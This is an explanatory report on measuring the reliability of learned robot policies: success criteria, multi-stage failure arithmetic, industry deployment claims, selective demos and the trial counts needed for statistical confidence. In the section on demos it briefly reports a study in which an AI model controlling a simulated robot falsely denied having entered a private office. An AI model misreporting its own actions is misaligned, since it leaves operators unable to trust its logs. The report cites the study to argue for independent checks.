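# Why the last percentage points of reliability are hard for learned robot policies

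## What does a reliability figure mean for a robot?

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and assembling objects. In factories it has mostly meant an arm that replays motions an engineer programmed, on parts that arrive in the same place every time. In recent years researchers and companies have begun to replace those fixed motions with a policy: a program, usually a large neural network, that has learned from data how to turn camera images and other sensor readings into robot motions. Such policies can fold laundry, make espresso and pick items out of cluttered bins, where no two attempts start from quite the same arrangement. They are also unreliable. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, puts even the most capable of them well short of human reliability. Often a policy gets to about 95 percent success on a task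 and then improves slowly, while factories and homes need failures to be ten to a thousand times rarer. (The target in Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a robot maker's account of its training methods, is 99.9 percent.)

### How engineers make a policy

Most training starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task through the robot, usually by steering its arms remotely. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) used 449 demonstrations, totalling about 13 hours, to train four existing policies to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another.

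Behaviour cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, and its objective doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an ordinary prediction problem: split the demonstrations into pairs of observation and action, then adjust the network until it gives the demonstrator's action a high probability.

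A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can take an instruction in words. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that adds 860 million parameters for motion to a general model of about four billion and issues 50 commands a second to the robot's joints and grippers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy attempts the task itself, and training makes the actions that led to a higher reward more likely. The reward can be very simple. For example, Amin and colleagues subtract one point for every time step and a large constant if the attempt fails, so the policy scores highest by succeeding quickly.

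Whatever the training method, a modern policy usually predicts an action chunk, a short run of future motions, from a single observation. At Humanoid, a chunk covers two seconds at 30 actions a second. The robot carries out the first six actions, which take 200 milliseconds, before the policy predicts again from new images. Until then, the arm's movements are based on the old images. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot-training effort since ACT, a 2023 model, has used chunks, because executing them gives higher success rates than recomputing every action.

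### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start until success, failure or a time-out. Roboticists call an episode a rollout when the policy itself runs it and someone records it. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a stated criterion. Someone has to set that criterion and judge whether each episode meets it, because a physical action produces no automatic signal of success or failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, contrast this with software, where a command returns a code for success or failure. When a gripper closes, it may be holding the cup, pinching its rim or holding nothing.

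People who watch the same episode can disagree about whether it succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, moved the cup about above the table for several seconds, and then set it down so that it tipped over. Two of the three authors watching called the episode a failure, and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing down the whole criterion beforehand (ice in the sink, cup back on the table, cup still upright) and having someone other than the person who wrote it do the scoring.

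A reliability figure depends on what counts as success, so two teams that both report 95 percent may have robots of quite different quality. In the espresso task of Amin and colleagues, the robot has 200 seconds and must not spill, so a good coffee at 210 seconds is a failure. One of their shirt-folding tests requires the collar to face up, which rules out some folds that a looser rule would accept. Humanoid counts a picking episode as a failure if it takes more than 30 seconds or if the robot reports a pick it did not make.

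### What the percentages come to

A workstation robot that repeats one task 2,000 times a day completes a cycle every 43 seconds if it runs around the clock.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 20 | 72 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 | 12 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 5 days |

Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent adds 4 percentage points and cuts failures fivefold. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 points but cuts failures tenfold. Engineers count this progress in nines, one for each tenfold cut in the failure rate. So 90, 99 and 99.9 percent are one, two and three nines, and 95 percent is about 1.3.

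If all that matters is a fixed cost per failure, the step to 99 percent is the bigger one, since it prevents 80 failures a day and the step to 99.9 prevents only 18. But the ratio by which failures fall determines how much longer the station can run unattended. At 95 percent, a person has to stay within reach all day. At 99.9 percent, someone has to come by twice a day, which one worker can manage for a whole row of stations. The ratio is also a better guide to the engineering work, because each new nine means removing nine in ten of the remaining failures, which occur less and less often for anyone to study.

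### Stages multiply, up to a point

Most useful tasks have several stages, and all of them must succeed. If the stages fail independently, the success rate of the whole task is the product of the stage success rates. Five stages at 99 percent each give a task success rate of $0.99^5 = 0.951$, which means 98 failures a day at the station. For the whole task to reach 99.9 percent, each stage must reach $0.999^{1/5}$, or about 99.98 percent. At rates this high, the task's failure rate is very nearly the sum of the stage failure rates, so each stage can fail about once in 5,000 attempts. The station runs 10,000 stages a day, so this allows about two failures a day.

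A single weak stage can also cause nearly all of a policy's failures. Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored a pancake-flipping policy stage by stage over 23 episodes. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but then lifted the pancake in only 5 episodes and finished the task in 4, a success rate of 17 percent. More practice at picking up the spatulas would not have raised that rate.

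Multiplying the stages' separate success rates assumes that the stages are independent, which is often false in real tasks. The calculation always holds if it multiplies the chance that stage one succeeds by the chance that stage two succeeds given the state in which stage one ended. In Agia's example, a robot must pick up a hook and use it to drag a block within reach. The robot can grasp the hook securely but in a way that keeps it from reaching the block. *VABAR* (2026), a simulated benchmark, scores a gear-assembly task as a whole because each inserted gear changes the geometry and contacts that the next one meets.

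In two recent measurements, the success rate for a sequence of skills was lower than the product of the skills' separate success rates. In one of them, from *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a simulated humanoid walks through a door and then to a target object. The success rates for the two skills tested separately multiply to 89 percent, but the robot completed both in sequence 71 percent of the time. It got through the door in 85 percent of runs and reached the object in 83 percent of those. It sometimes missed the object because it left the doorway facing a direction from which its camera could not see it.

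Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, found a wider gap, also in simulation, with a robot that moves between work areas. Their policy succeeded on 80 percent of single subtasks. If subtasks failed independently, the average success rate over 20 tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks each would be 41 percent, but the robot completed only 19 of 100 episodes. Nearly half of the 81 failures began outside the handling of objects: the planning software lost track of what the robot had already done, or the base stopped where the arm could not work properly. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from steps that the 80 percent figure doesn't cover, rather than from one stage spoiling the next.

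A shared cause of failure can also make a task's success rate higher than the product of its stages' success rates. Suppose glare from a window ruins one episode in a hundred, and in those episodes all five stages would fail. Each stage tested by itself succeeds 99 percent of the time, and so does the whole task, because the failures all occur in the same episodes.

Retries raise a stage's success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the robot may try $k$ times, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so three attempts raise a 90 percent success rate to 99.9 percent. But the robot has to detect a failure before it can retry. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the success rate of a stage with one recovery attempt as $p + (1-p)\,d\,r$, where $d$ is the chance of detecting a failure and $r$ is the chance that the recovery then works. With $p$ at 0.95 and both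 $d$ and $r$ at 0.9, the stage succeeds about 99 percent of the time, provided that the failed attempt did no hidden damage.

Retries can raise a stage's reliability only so far, because the checker mistakes some failures for successes. Under the formula of Wang, Wang and colleagues, a stage that succeeds on 95 percent of attempts, with a checker that is right 95 percent of the time, levels off at about 99.7 percent however many times the robot retries.

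The power of $k$ also assumes that attempts are independent. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves that if nothing in the policy's input changes after a failure, the policy repeats its choice, so retrying cannot help where that choice was wrong. Even independent retries can leave a weak stage unreliable. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) calculates that six attempts would bring one such stage to only 88 percent, which implies a success rate of about 30 percent per attempt.

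### Success rate, speed and the need for rescue

Because a robot can retry a failed grasp, its success rate per task can be much higher than its success rate per grasp attempt. A robot at the company Humanoid moves steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, and only 60 to 67 percent of its grasp attempts succeed, depending on the version of the policy. Yet the company saw no case in its tests where an operator had to step in, because the robot tries again when a grasp fails. The grasp success rate therefore affects throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, but has little effect on whether the job gets done.

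An intervention is a moment when a person must correct, rescue or reset the robot. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) reports a test in which a humanoid repeated a logistics task for an hour, with an intervention counted whenever a cycle overran its time limit or an operator stopped the machine. The robot completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7 percent. On average, 137 seconds passed between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour. Interventions this frequent mean that a person has to stand next to the robot, even though a success rate of 83 percent may sound tolerable for an early system.

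Mean time between failures, the usual measure for industrial machines, also depends on speed. At the station running 2,000 cycles a day, a policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time fails every 12 hours on average. At half the pace, it fails every 24 hours, even though its success rate is the same. A long run without a failure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cycles it contained.

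The measures can rank policies in different orders. Of the four policies that Arkhangelskiy tested, ACT had the fewest safety stops, in 2.0 percent of episodes against 4.2 percent for each of the two policies with the best throughput. But it took about 30 percent longer per item, failures included. The count of safety stops also leaves out items that fell outside the bins. Arkhangelskiy proposes reporting a curve that shows the share of items the robot has placed within any given time. The success rate is the height of the curve at the time limit. If a policy has many unrecoverable failures, its curve flattens out well below 100 percent.

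None of these numbers measures how bad a failure is. Arkhangelskiy treats a time-out as a slow run that might still have finished, and reserves "hard failure" for items lost or left lying at the end and for safety stops. Failures on a production line vary more in severity. A missed grasp wastes a few seconds, a dropped glass cannot be recovered, and a jammed part can stop the station and everything downstream until someone arrives. A false report of success can do more harm than a reported failure, because the next stage starts without the part it needs. For that reason, the checking step in *From Dialogue to Execution* reports failure whenever the outcome is uncertain.

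Suppose a station runs 2,000 cycles a day and fails on 100 of them. Of those failures, 99 are time-outs that clear on the next cycle, and one jams the line. A second station runs the same number of cycles and fails only 20 times a day, but every failure is a jam. The second station has the higher success rate, 99 percent against 95, but it stops the line twenty times as often.

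## How reliable are learned policies in late 2026, and what do public demos leave out?

Learned grasping policies already succeeded about 95 percent of the time in 2018 and 2019. Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained QT-Opt (2018) by reinforcement learning on more than 580,000 grasp attempts by real arms, and it lifted unfamiliar objects 96 percent of the time. Mahler and colleagues at Berkeley trained Dex-Net 4.0 (2019) on simulated images to choose between a suction cup and a gripper. It cleared bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with over 95 percent reliability, at more than 300 picks an hour.

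One of the most widely reported factory results of November 2026 is also a 96 percent success rate, but on a much harder task. QT-Opt succeeded if it lifted any object, whereas the 2026 robot, a humanoid with five-fingered hands, had to find the right part and put it in the right container. Reported success rates probably stay in the mid-nineties partly because researchers tend to move to a harder task once a policy does well on an easy one, and few spend years removing the last failures.

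### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, on 10 November 2026. It had tested the model with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz in a proof of concept on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

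At a station running 2,000 cycles a day, a 96 percent success rate means 80 failures a day. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task ran, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line moved. The figure could therefore stand for 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The coverage also gives no count of interventions, so a reader can't tell whether a person was correcting the robot's mistakes.

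It also matters whether the 96 percent is a rate per bracket or per set of brackets. The robot picks brackets in the order the line needs them, so its product is a filled set of containers. Suppose a set holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If 96 percent is the rate per bracket, only 66 percent of sets come out complete. If it is the rate per set, the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

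Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of post-training (further training of an existing model) with a large improvement. He added that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). That is encouraging, since new surroundings often hurt a policy's performance. But if the improvement came from post-training, a factory with a different job shouldn't expect a 96 percent success rate from the model on the first day.

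DeepMind's laboratory results give a better idea of what the model does across many jobs. It tested more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 gives success rates for seven of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
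| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

This is fast progress. Five of the seven tasks were out of reach for the earlier model, and the new one does most of them more than half the time. But the new model is still far from factory reliability, since only two of its seven success rates are above 90 percent. DeepMind's summary figure, a gain of 30 to 100 percent depending on the type of task, is relative to the earlier model, so a rise from 5 to 10 percent counts as a 100 percent gain, as does a rise from 45 to 90.

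These results are hard to compare with those from the previous release. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a vendor's summary of the model DeepMind released in July 2026, gives 32 percent for using a dustpan. In November, DeepMind's "earlier model" scored zero on sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. That baseline may have been a different model, or the robot, the hands or the rubbish may have changed. July's 32 percent and November's 52 percent are therefore probably not directly comparable.

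The July figures vary just as widely. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, presumably because it first has to line up the thread. Another version of the robot picked objects off a shelf in 76 percent of attempts and off the floor in 46 percent. Two-fingered grippers did better on precise insertion, at 90 percent.

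DeepMind's claims about dexterity grew faster than these numbers improved. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described human-level dexterity as something the team was still working towards. By November, Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, listed it as a feature. Folding trousers successfully two times in five is below human level.

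### AgiBot's six days on camera

The highest success rate from any factory in 2026 comes from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker that livestreamed several of its G2 robots working in the inspection section of a consumer-electronics line from 23 to 28 June. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a brief report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives more than 64 hours of operation, 17,625 units and a success rate of 99.99 percent.

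If each unit counts as one attempt, that rate allows one or two failures, since three would have rounded to 99.98 percent. The pace depends on how the 64 hours were counted. If they are clock time, the robots together finished a unit every 13 seconds. If they are the sum of each robot's hours, the livestream was much shorter, and four robots would have reached the total in 16 hours.

何 does not say what counted as a success. A unit might have counted if it left the section in good condition, or only if the robot handled it on the first try without help. A person might have cleared a jam between two units without affecting the score. 何 also does not say how much of the robots' behaviour was learned. An inspection line handles the same product repeatedly, which suits conventional programmed motions, and those can be extremely reliable without learning. A G2 might use a learned policy for everything,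 or only to find the part before a conventional program takes over.

The livestream is decent evidence that a robot station can run for days on a real line with very few failures, but it is weak evidence about learned policies. The gap between 99.99 percent in the livestream and 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz may have more to do with the two jobs than with the two companies' models.

### Robots at work, with people on call

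Companies that rent out robots have to count failures because someone must deal with each one. Two such companies described their experience in a February article from Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops the π series of robot models.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. One of them, running the model π0.6, packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. When the policy has trouble, a remote team takes over so the order still goes out correctly. The customer therefore sees a much higher success rate than the policy achieves alone.

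Ultra doesn't define autonomy in the article. Weave, the other company, measures it as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The failure rate would still depend on how long each rescue took. At 150 items an hour, roughly Ultra's pace, the robot would handle 1,200 items in a shift. If each rescue took 30 seconds, there were about 35 rescues, and 97.1 percent of items needed no help. If each took two minutes, there were about nine, and 99.3 percent of items needed no help.

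Weave's robots fold laundry, including at a laundromat in San Francisco, where sizes and fabrics vary with what customers bring in. Remote specialists step in when a garment would not otherwise end up presentable. Weave reports that when Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's early training, interventions per load fell by half and missed grasps by 42 percent. Halving interventions eases the specialists' workload, but it is only about a third of a nine, since each added nine of reliability requires a tenfold reduction.

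The longest of these records is from Figure, an American humanoid maker, which in November 2025 published an account of eleven months at a BMW plant. Its robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture, and Figure counted more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running. It tracked accuracy against a target of over 99 percent correct placements per shift, and interventions against a target of zero. These reliability numbers are targets, not measured results. At exactly 99 percent accuracy, 900 of 90,000 parts would have been misplaced.

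| Deployment | Task | Length of run | What the headline figure measures | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz | Sorting brackets | Not disclosed | 96% success, per bracket or per set | Not stated |
| AgiBot | Electronics inspection line | Six days, 64 hours in total | 99.99% success, undefined | Not stated |
| Ultra | Packing orders | One shift | 96.4% autonomy, probably by time | Remote team |
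| Weave | Folding laundry | Per load | Interventions, down by half | Remote specialists |
| Figure, BMW | Loading sheet metal | Eleven months, 1,250 hours | Target of over 99% placements | Target of none |

The figures in this table can't be ranked because they have different denominators (attempts, units, minutes, loads) and the jobs range from handling identical electronic devices to handling a stranger's laundry. Retries also make the figures harder to compare. Weave counts missed grasps only when two or more happen in a row, so it doesn't count a single miss followed by a good grasp, and Ultra praises π0.6 for finding its own ways to recover. Scoring only first attempts would give a lower number for the same robot.

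The companies also choose which results to publish. They have good reason to write about the deployments that went well, and a customer's least varied task will give the best figure. The table therefore probably overstates how reliable learned policies are at the average customer's site. Somewhat higher figures exist for single tasks in laboratories. RL-100, for example, reported no failures in its tests after trial-and-error practice.

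### What happens over many tasks

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every policy faces the same tasks under the same rules. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several of them. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the best policy in August 2026 completed 25 percent of tasks at least 80 percent of the time. That share had risen by only eight points over the previous year, but it reached 43 percent by November. The top two models in Playground's index are now GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both general-purpose language models.

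The 80 percent threshold is low by factory standards. A policy that just meets it would fail 400 times a day at the station that runs 2,000 cycles a day, and on the other 57 percent of tasks even the best policy does worse. Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, if the pace since September holds. That would greatly widen the range of tasks robots can do, but reliability would still be only about 90 percent, or one nine.

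Tasks from real workplaces are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that opened to the public on 28 November, has ten scenes, such as making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation. These scores are consistent with Playground's index, which rates a policy by its odds of beating π0, an older VLA. A policy can easily beat an old model and still fail at a whole shift's work in a café.

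Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. *RoboDojo*, for instance, has several versions. The original, *RoboDojo* (2026), tests policies in simulation and on real robots, with groups of tasks for different abilities. One group requires precise motion, since a small error in the path can prevent an insertion. Another has eight tasks with instructions that are new to the policy but require skills it was trained on. On a subset of *RoboDojo*, GPT-6 Astra combined with the VLA π0.5 succeeded 48 percent of the time, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). On a variant called RoboDojo-Agent, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 points and the leading system 46.58, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*.

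RoboDojo-RC comes from robocurve, a Y Combinator start-up that evaluates AI models on robots. Its November 2026 result was 97 percent overall, twice the figure on the *RoboDojo* subset, but the success rate on one task, putting the cap on a pen, was 60 percent.

A high average can hide a weak task like that. If thirteen tasks succeed every time and the fourteenth, capping pens, succeeds 60 percent of the time, the average is 97.1 percent. Someone who bought the robot to cap 2,000 pens a day based on that average would expect about 60 failures a day and get about 800. Adding more easy tasks to the test would raise the average without making the robot any better at capping pens.

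Published success counts help, but a total doesn't show how the failures are distributed across tasks. In ACE-CaP-0, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote control programs for a two-armed robot, which then ran them without the model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* reports eight tasks with 30 trials each and an overall success rate of 92.1 percent. These programs aren't policies in the usual sense, but the same arithmetic applies. The 19 failures could be spread evenly, at about two per task, or they could all belong to one task that worked 37 percent of the time while the other seven never failed. A buyer needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

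Comparing policies is slow even with good benchmarks. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists the expense of running benchmarks as one reason it is so hard to tell which policies are better. A robot has to do each task in real time, and someone usually has to put the objects back, whereas a language model can answer ten thousand test questions overnight.

### What a public demo leaves out

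Most people, including many buyers, judge robots by videos and live shows, but even honest demos give almost no information about reliability. A policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of completing ten runs without a failure, since $0.95^{10} = 0.599$. A policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance. An audience that sees ten clean runs can't tell which policy it watched, although the first fails fifty times as often as the second. Confirming a 99.9 percent success rate takes thousands of runs.

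A company can also film a task repeatedly and show only a take that goes well. Parada's July announcement describes Gemini Robotics 2 as able to seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand, but gives no success rate. According to Labellerr, the rate was 40 percent, which would give a 92 percent chance of at least one success in five takes. Nothing suggests that DeepMind concealed the other takes, and it is fair to say that a robot can do a task it completes 40 percent of the time. But a viewer who sees only one successful take can't distinguish this policy from one that never fails.

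O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, complains that the same selection happens in research, where laboratories report successful grasps and leave out the rest. Sometimes the selection is openly part of the task. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a viral September post in which an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The results were very good after five iterations, which is fine for a painting, but on a production line the first four attempts would be scrap.

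How a robot is prepared for a demo matters as much as which footage is selected afterwards. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2 on the tasks in its videos, using human teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. In one of those videos, an Apollo 2 responds to a single instruction by walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on the bottom shelf. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* rightly stresses the difficulty of coordinating legs, torso, arms and hands from one prompt. But the video doesn't show how well the robot would do with a different can, or with the same can on its side.

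A policy's measured success rate can depend heavily on where objects start. For example, a policy might succeed 99 percent of the time when the object is where it was in training, and 70 percent of the time when it is elsewhere. A demo that always returns the object to its training position would show a success rate of about 99 percent. In a home where half of the objects are elsewhere, the rate would be 84.5 percent.

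Public demos also usually leave out the person who resets the scene. Between takes, someone straightens the towel, empties the bin and moves the arm to its starting pose. A robot at work has to start each cycle from whatever the last one left behind. After a failed fold, that may be a crumpled shirt half off the table, which is a harder start than any in the public demo. Clean resets therefore hide the failures that follow from earlier failures and the labour of preventing them.

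Remote control is harder to rule out from a video. The equipment for recording demonstrations is already connected to the robot, so a person could do the task in place of the policy, and the motions would look much the same. A person might also take over for just the two seconds in which the gripper would have slipped, as the remote teams at Ultra and Weave openly do. Without a recording of when a person had control, a viewer can't tell whether the policy would have succeeded without help.

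Speed is easier to judge, provided the video shows a clock. Parada conceded in July that the robots still had some way to go in speed of movement, and Playground, though enthusiastic about the recent gains, calls robots "still slow". Playing a clip at eight times normal speed makes a four-minute task last 30 seconds, and cutting the pauses has a similar effect. A robot that takes four minutes is too slow for a station that needs a part every 43 seconds, even if it always succeeds.

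A live audience can see whether the towel is folded, but when a company publishes a total over thousands of cycles, the count may come from the robot's own reports, which can be wrong. If a robot fails 5 percent of the time and reports half of those failures as successes, its log will show a success rate of 97.5 percent instead of 95. Some false reports may involve more than faulty perception. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models controlling a simulated robot in everyday situations. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so 62 percent is not a rate to expect in use, but the result is a reason to check a robot's account of its work against a camera or a scale.

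Some failures are too rare or develop too slowly to appear in even a long video. At 43 seconds per cycle, a two-minute clip holds about three attempts, and a policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time would fail less than once, on average, in a ten-hour livestream. Problems that build up slowly, such as a gripper pad wearing smooth or a camera shifting in its mount, may not appear in the first day. AgiBot's livestream and Ultra's full-shift recording are still much better evidence than a highlight reel, because a long continuous recording leaves less room for choosing the best take and shows how the robot handles the mess from its previous attempt. Even a continuous recording can't show whether the policy or a human operator was controlling the robot.

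Publishing every attempt would go further. O'Shei describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 real robots in 140 environments and to release all the rollouts, including failures. At 43 seconds per attempt, 10,000 hours would allow about 830,000 attempts, or 6,000 per environment. If 50 policies shared them equally, each would get about 120 attempts in each environment. That would be enough to detect a failure rate of one in twenty, but confirming a rate as low as one in a thousand would take far more attempts.

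## How many trials show that a policy is 99.9 percent reliable?

To work out how many trials a claim of 99.9 percent requires, treat each episode as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "failure" with the same unknown probability $q$ every time. The chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is then $(1-q)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $q$ that would give such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left is the one for which $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so

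$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Twenty clean trials still allow a failure rate of 14 percent. With 250 clean trials the limit falls to 1.2 percent, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.3 percent, so RL-100's 1,000 successes support a claim of 99.7 percent. (*Physical AI* gives a more cautious limit for 20 successes in 20 trials, a failure rate of up to 16.8 percent, because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5 percent for errors in each direction.)

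| Success rate to show | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Robot time if none fails, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 2.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 25 hours |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 10 days |

A company can run a robot for 25 hours, but its policy may not pass the test. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has only a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. To be fairly confident of passing, a team therefore needs a policy that fails several times less often than the rate it wants to claim.

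The team also has to decide before testing how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If it plans for 2,995 trials with no failures, but responds to a single failure by extending the test to 4,740 trials and allowing that one failure, its chance of approving a policy that fails once in a thousand trials rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, because the policy gets a second chance to pass.

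### Telling two policies apart

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one, and small differences take many trials to detect. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a policy with a 60 percent success rate from one with a 70 percent rate takes about 356 trials of each. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of seeing one where none exists. By the same formula, telling 98 from 99 percent takes about 2,320 trials of each, or 39 hours of robot time in total. Telling 99.8 from 99.9 percent takes about 23,500 of each. Both improvements halve the failure rate, but the second takes about ten times as many trials to detect because failures are ten times rarer.

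Research tests use far fewer trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and reports that this leaves a measured rate near 90 percent uncertain by about 19 points either way. With 100 episodes, the uncertainty is still about 6 points.

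The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which two policies get 20 trials each and their scores differ by 18 points. The chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better is still above one in ten. Many published improvements of a few points may therefore be noise.

### What breaks the coin-toss model

These numbers hold only if trials are independent and the failure rate stays constant. Suppose a robot empties the same bin 3,000 times in a day, under the same lamps, with parts from one batch. That gives 3,000 trials of gripping but only one of handling a new batch. If one batch in twenty is too shiny for the robot's camera, the test has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. Showing that fewer than 5 percent of batches cause trouble takes 59 batches, however many parts each one holds.

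*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, has a similar problem. The scene is not reset between jobs, so one mistake can spoil the results of several. The paper recommends treating a whole run as the statistical unit, or otherwise allowing for the dependence between jobs. In the worst case, a run of 50 jobs provides little more evidence than a single trial.

Success rates can also vary widely between settings. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested each policy in four settings, with 15 attempts in each. One policy, trained on robot data alone, poured beads successfully in 2, 4, 10 and 10 of its 15 attempts. Its average success rate was 43 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 31 to 57 percent, but its rate in every setting fell outside that interval. The interval describes the average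 over these four settings, so it is a poor guide to the success rate in a new one.

Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) for each amount of training data. Choosing the best one is sensible, but its score will tend to be too high if the same trials are used to choose it and to measure its success rate. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90 percent and each gets 20 trials, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one scores 20 out of 20. Running new trials of the chosen checkpoint would remove the bias.

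Scoring also adds errors, particularly when the people who built a policy judge whether it succeeded. The Toyota Research Institute measured these errors in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A separate group rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts on real robots and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.31 percent of cases.

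An error of that size hardly matters for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it is 23 times the failure rate of a policy that is 99.9 percent reliable. Scorers would probably make fewer mistakes if nearly every episode were a clear success. Still, in a test that allows no failures, missing a single failure can turn a fail into a pass.

Conditions also drift during a test, as parts wear, daylight changes and the person resetting the scene gets tired. In one training run at the company Humanoid, the robot's reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75 because the task had become easier, while the training had produced no measurable improvement. Humanoid could tell because it had used a frozen reference policy, which the training didn't change, for about 10 percent of the episodes, mixed in with the rest, and that policy's reward rose just as much.

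Any team that trains or tests over several days should also run a reference policy alongside the new one, because otherwise it could mistake a change in the workplace for a change in the robot. Using the reference in ten percent of episodes is enough to detect a large drift, but it is inefficient for measuring small gains. If the reference succeeds 98 percent of the time and the new policy 99 percent, showing the difference takes about 16,000 episodes with a one-to-nine split and about 4,640 with an even split. The comparison also measures only the difference between the two policies. If the lighting in the test hall is unusually good, both may do worse at the customer's site.

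### Fairer comparisons from fewer trials

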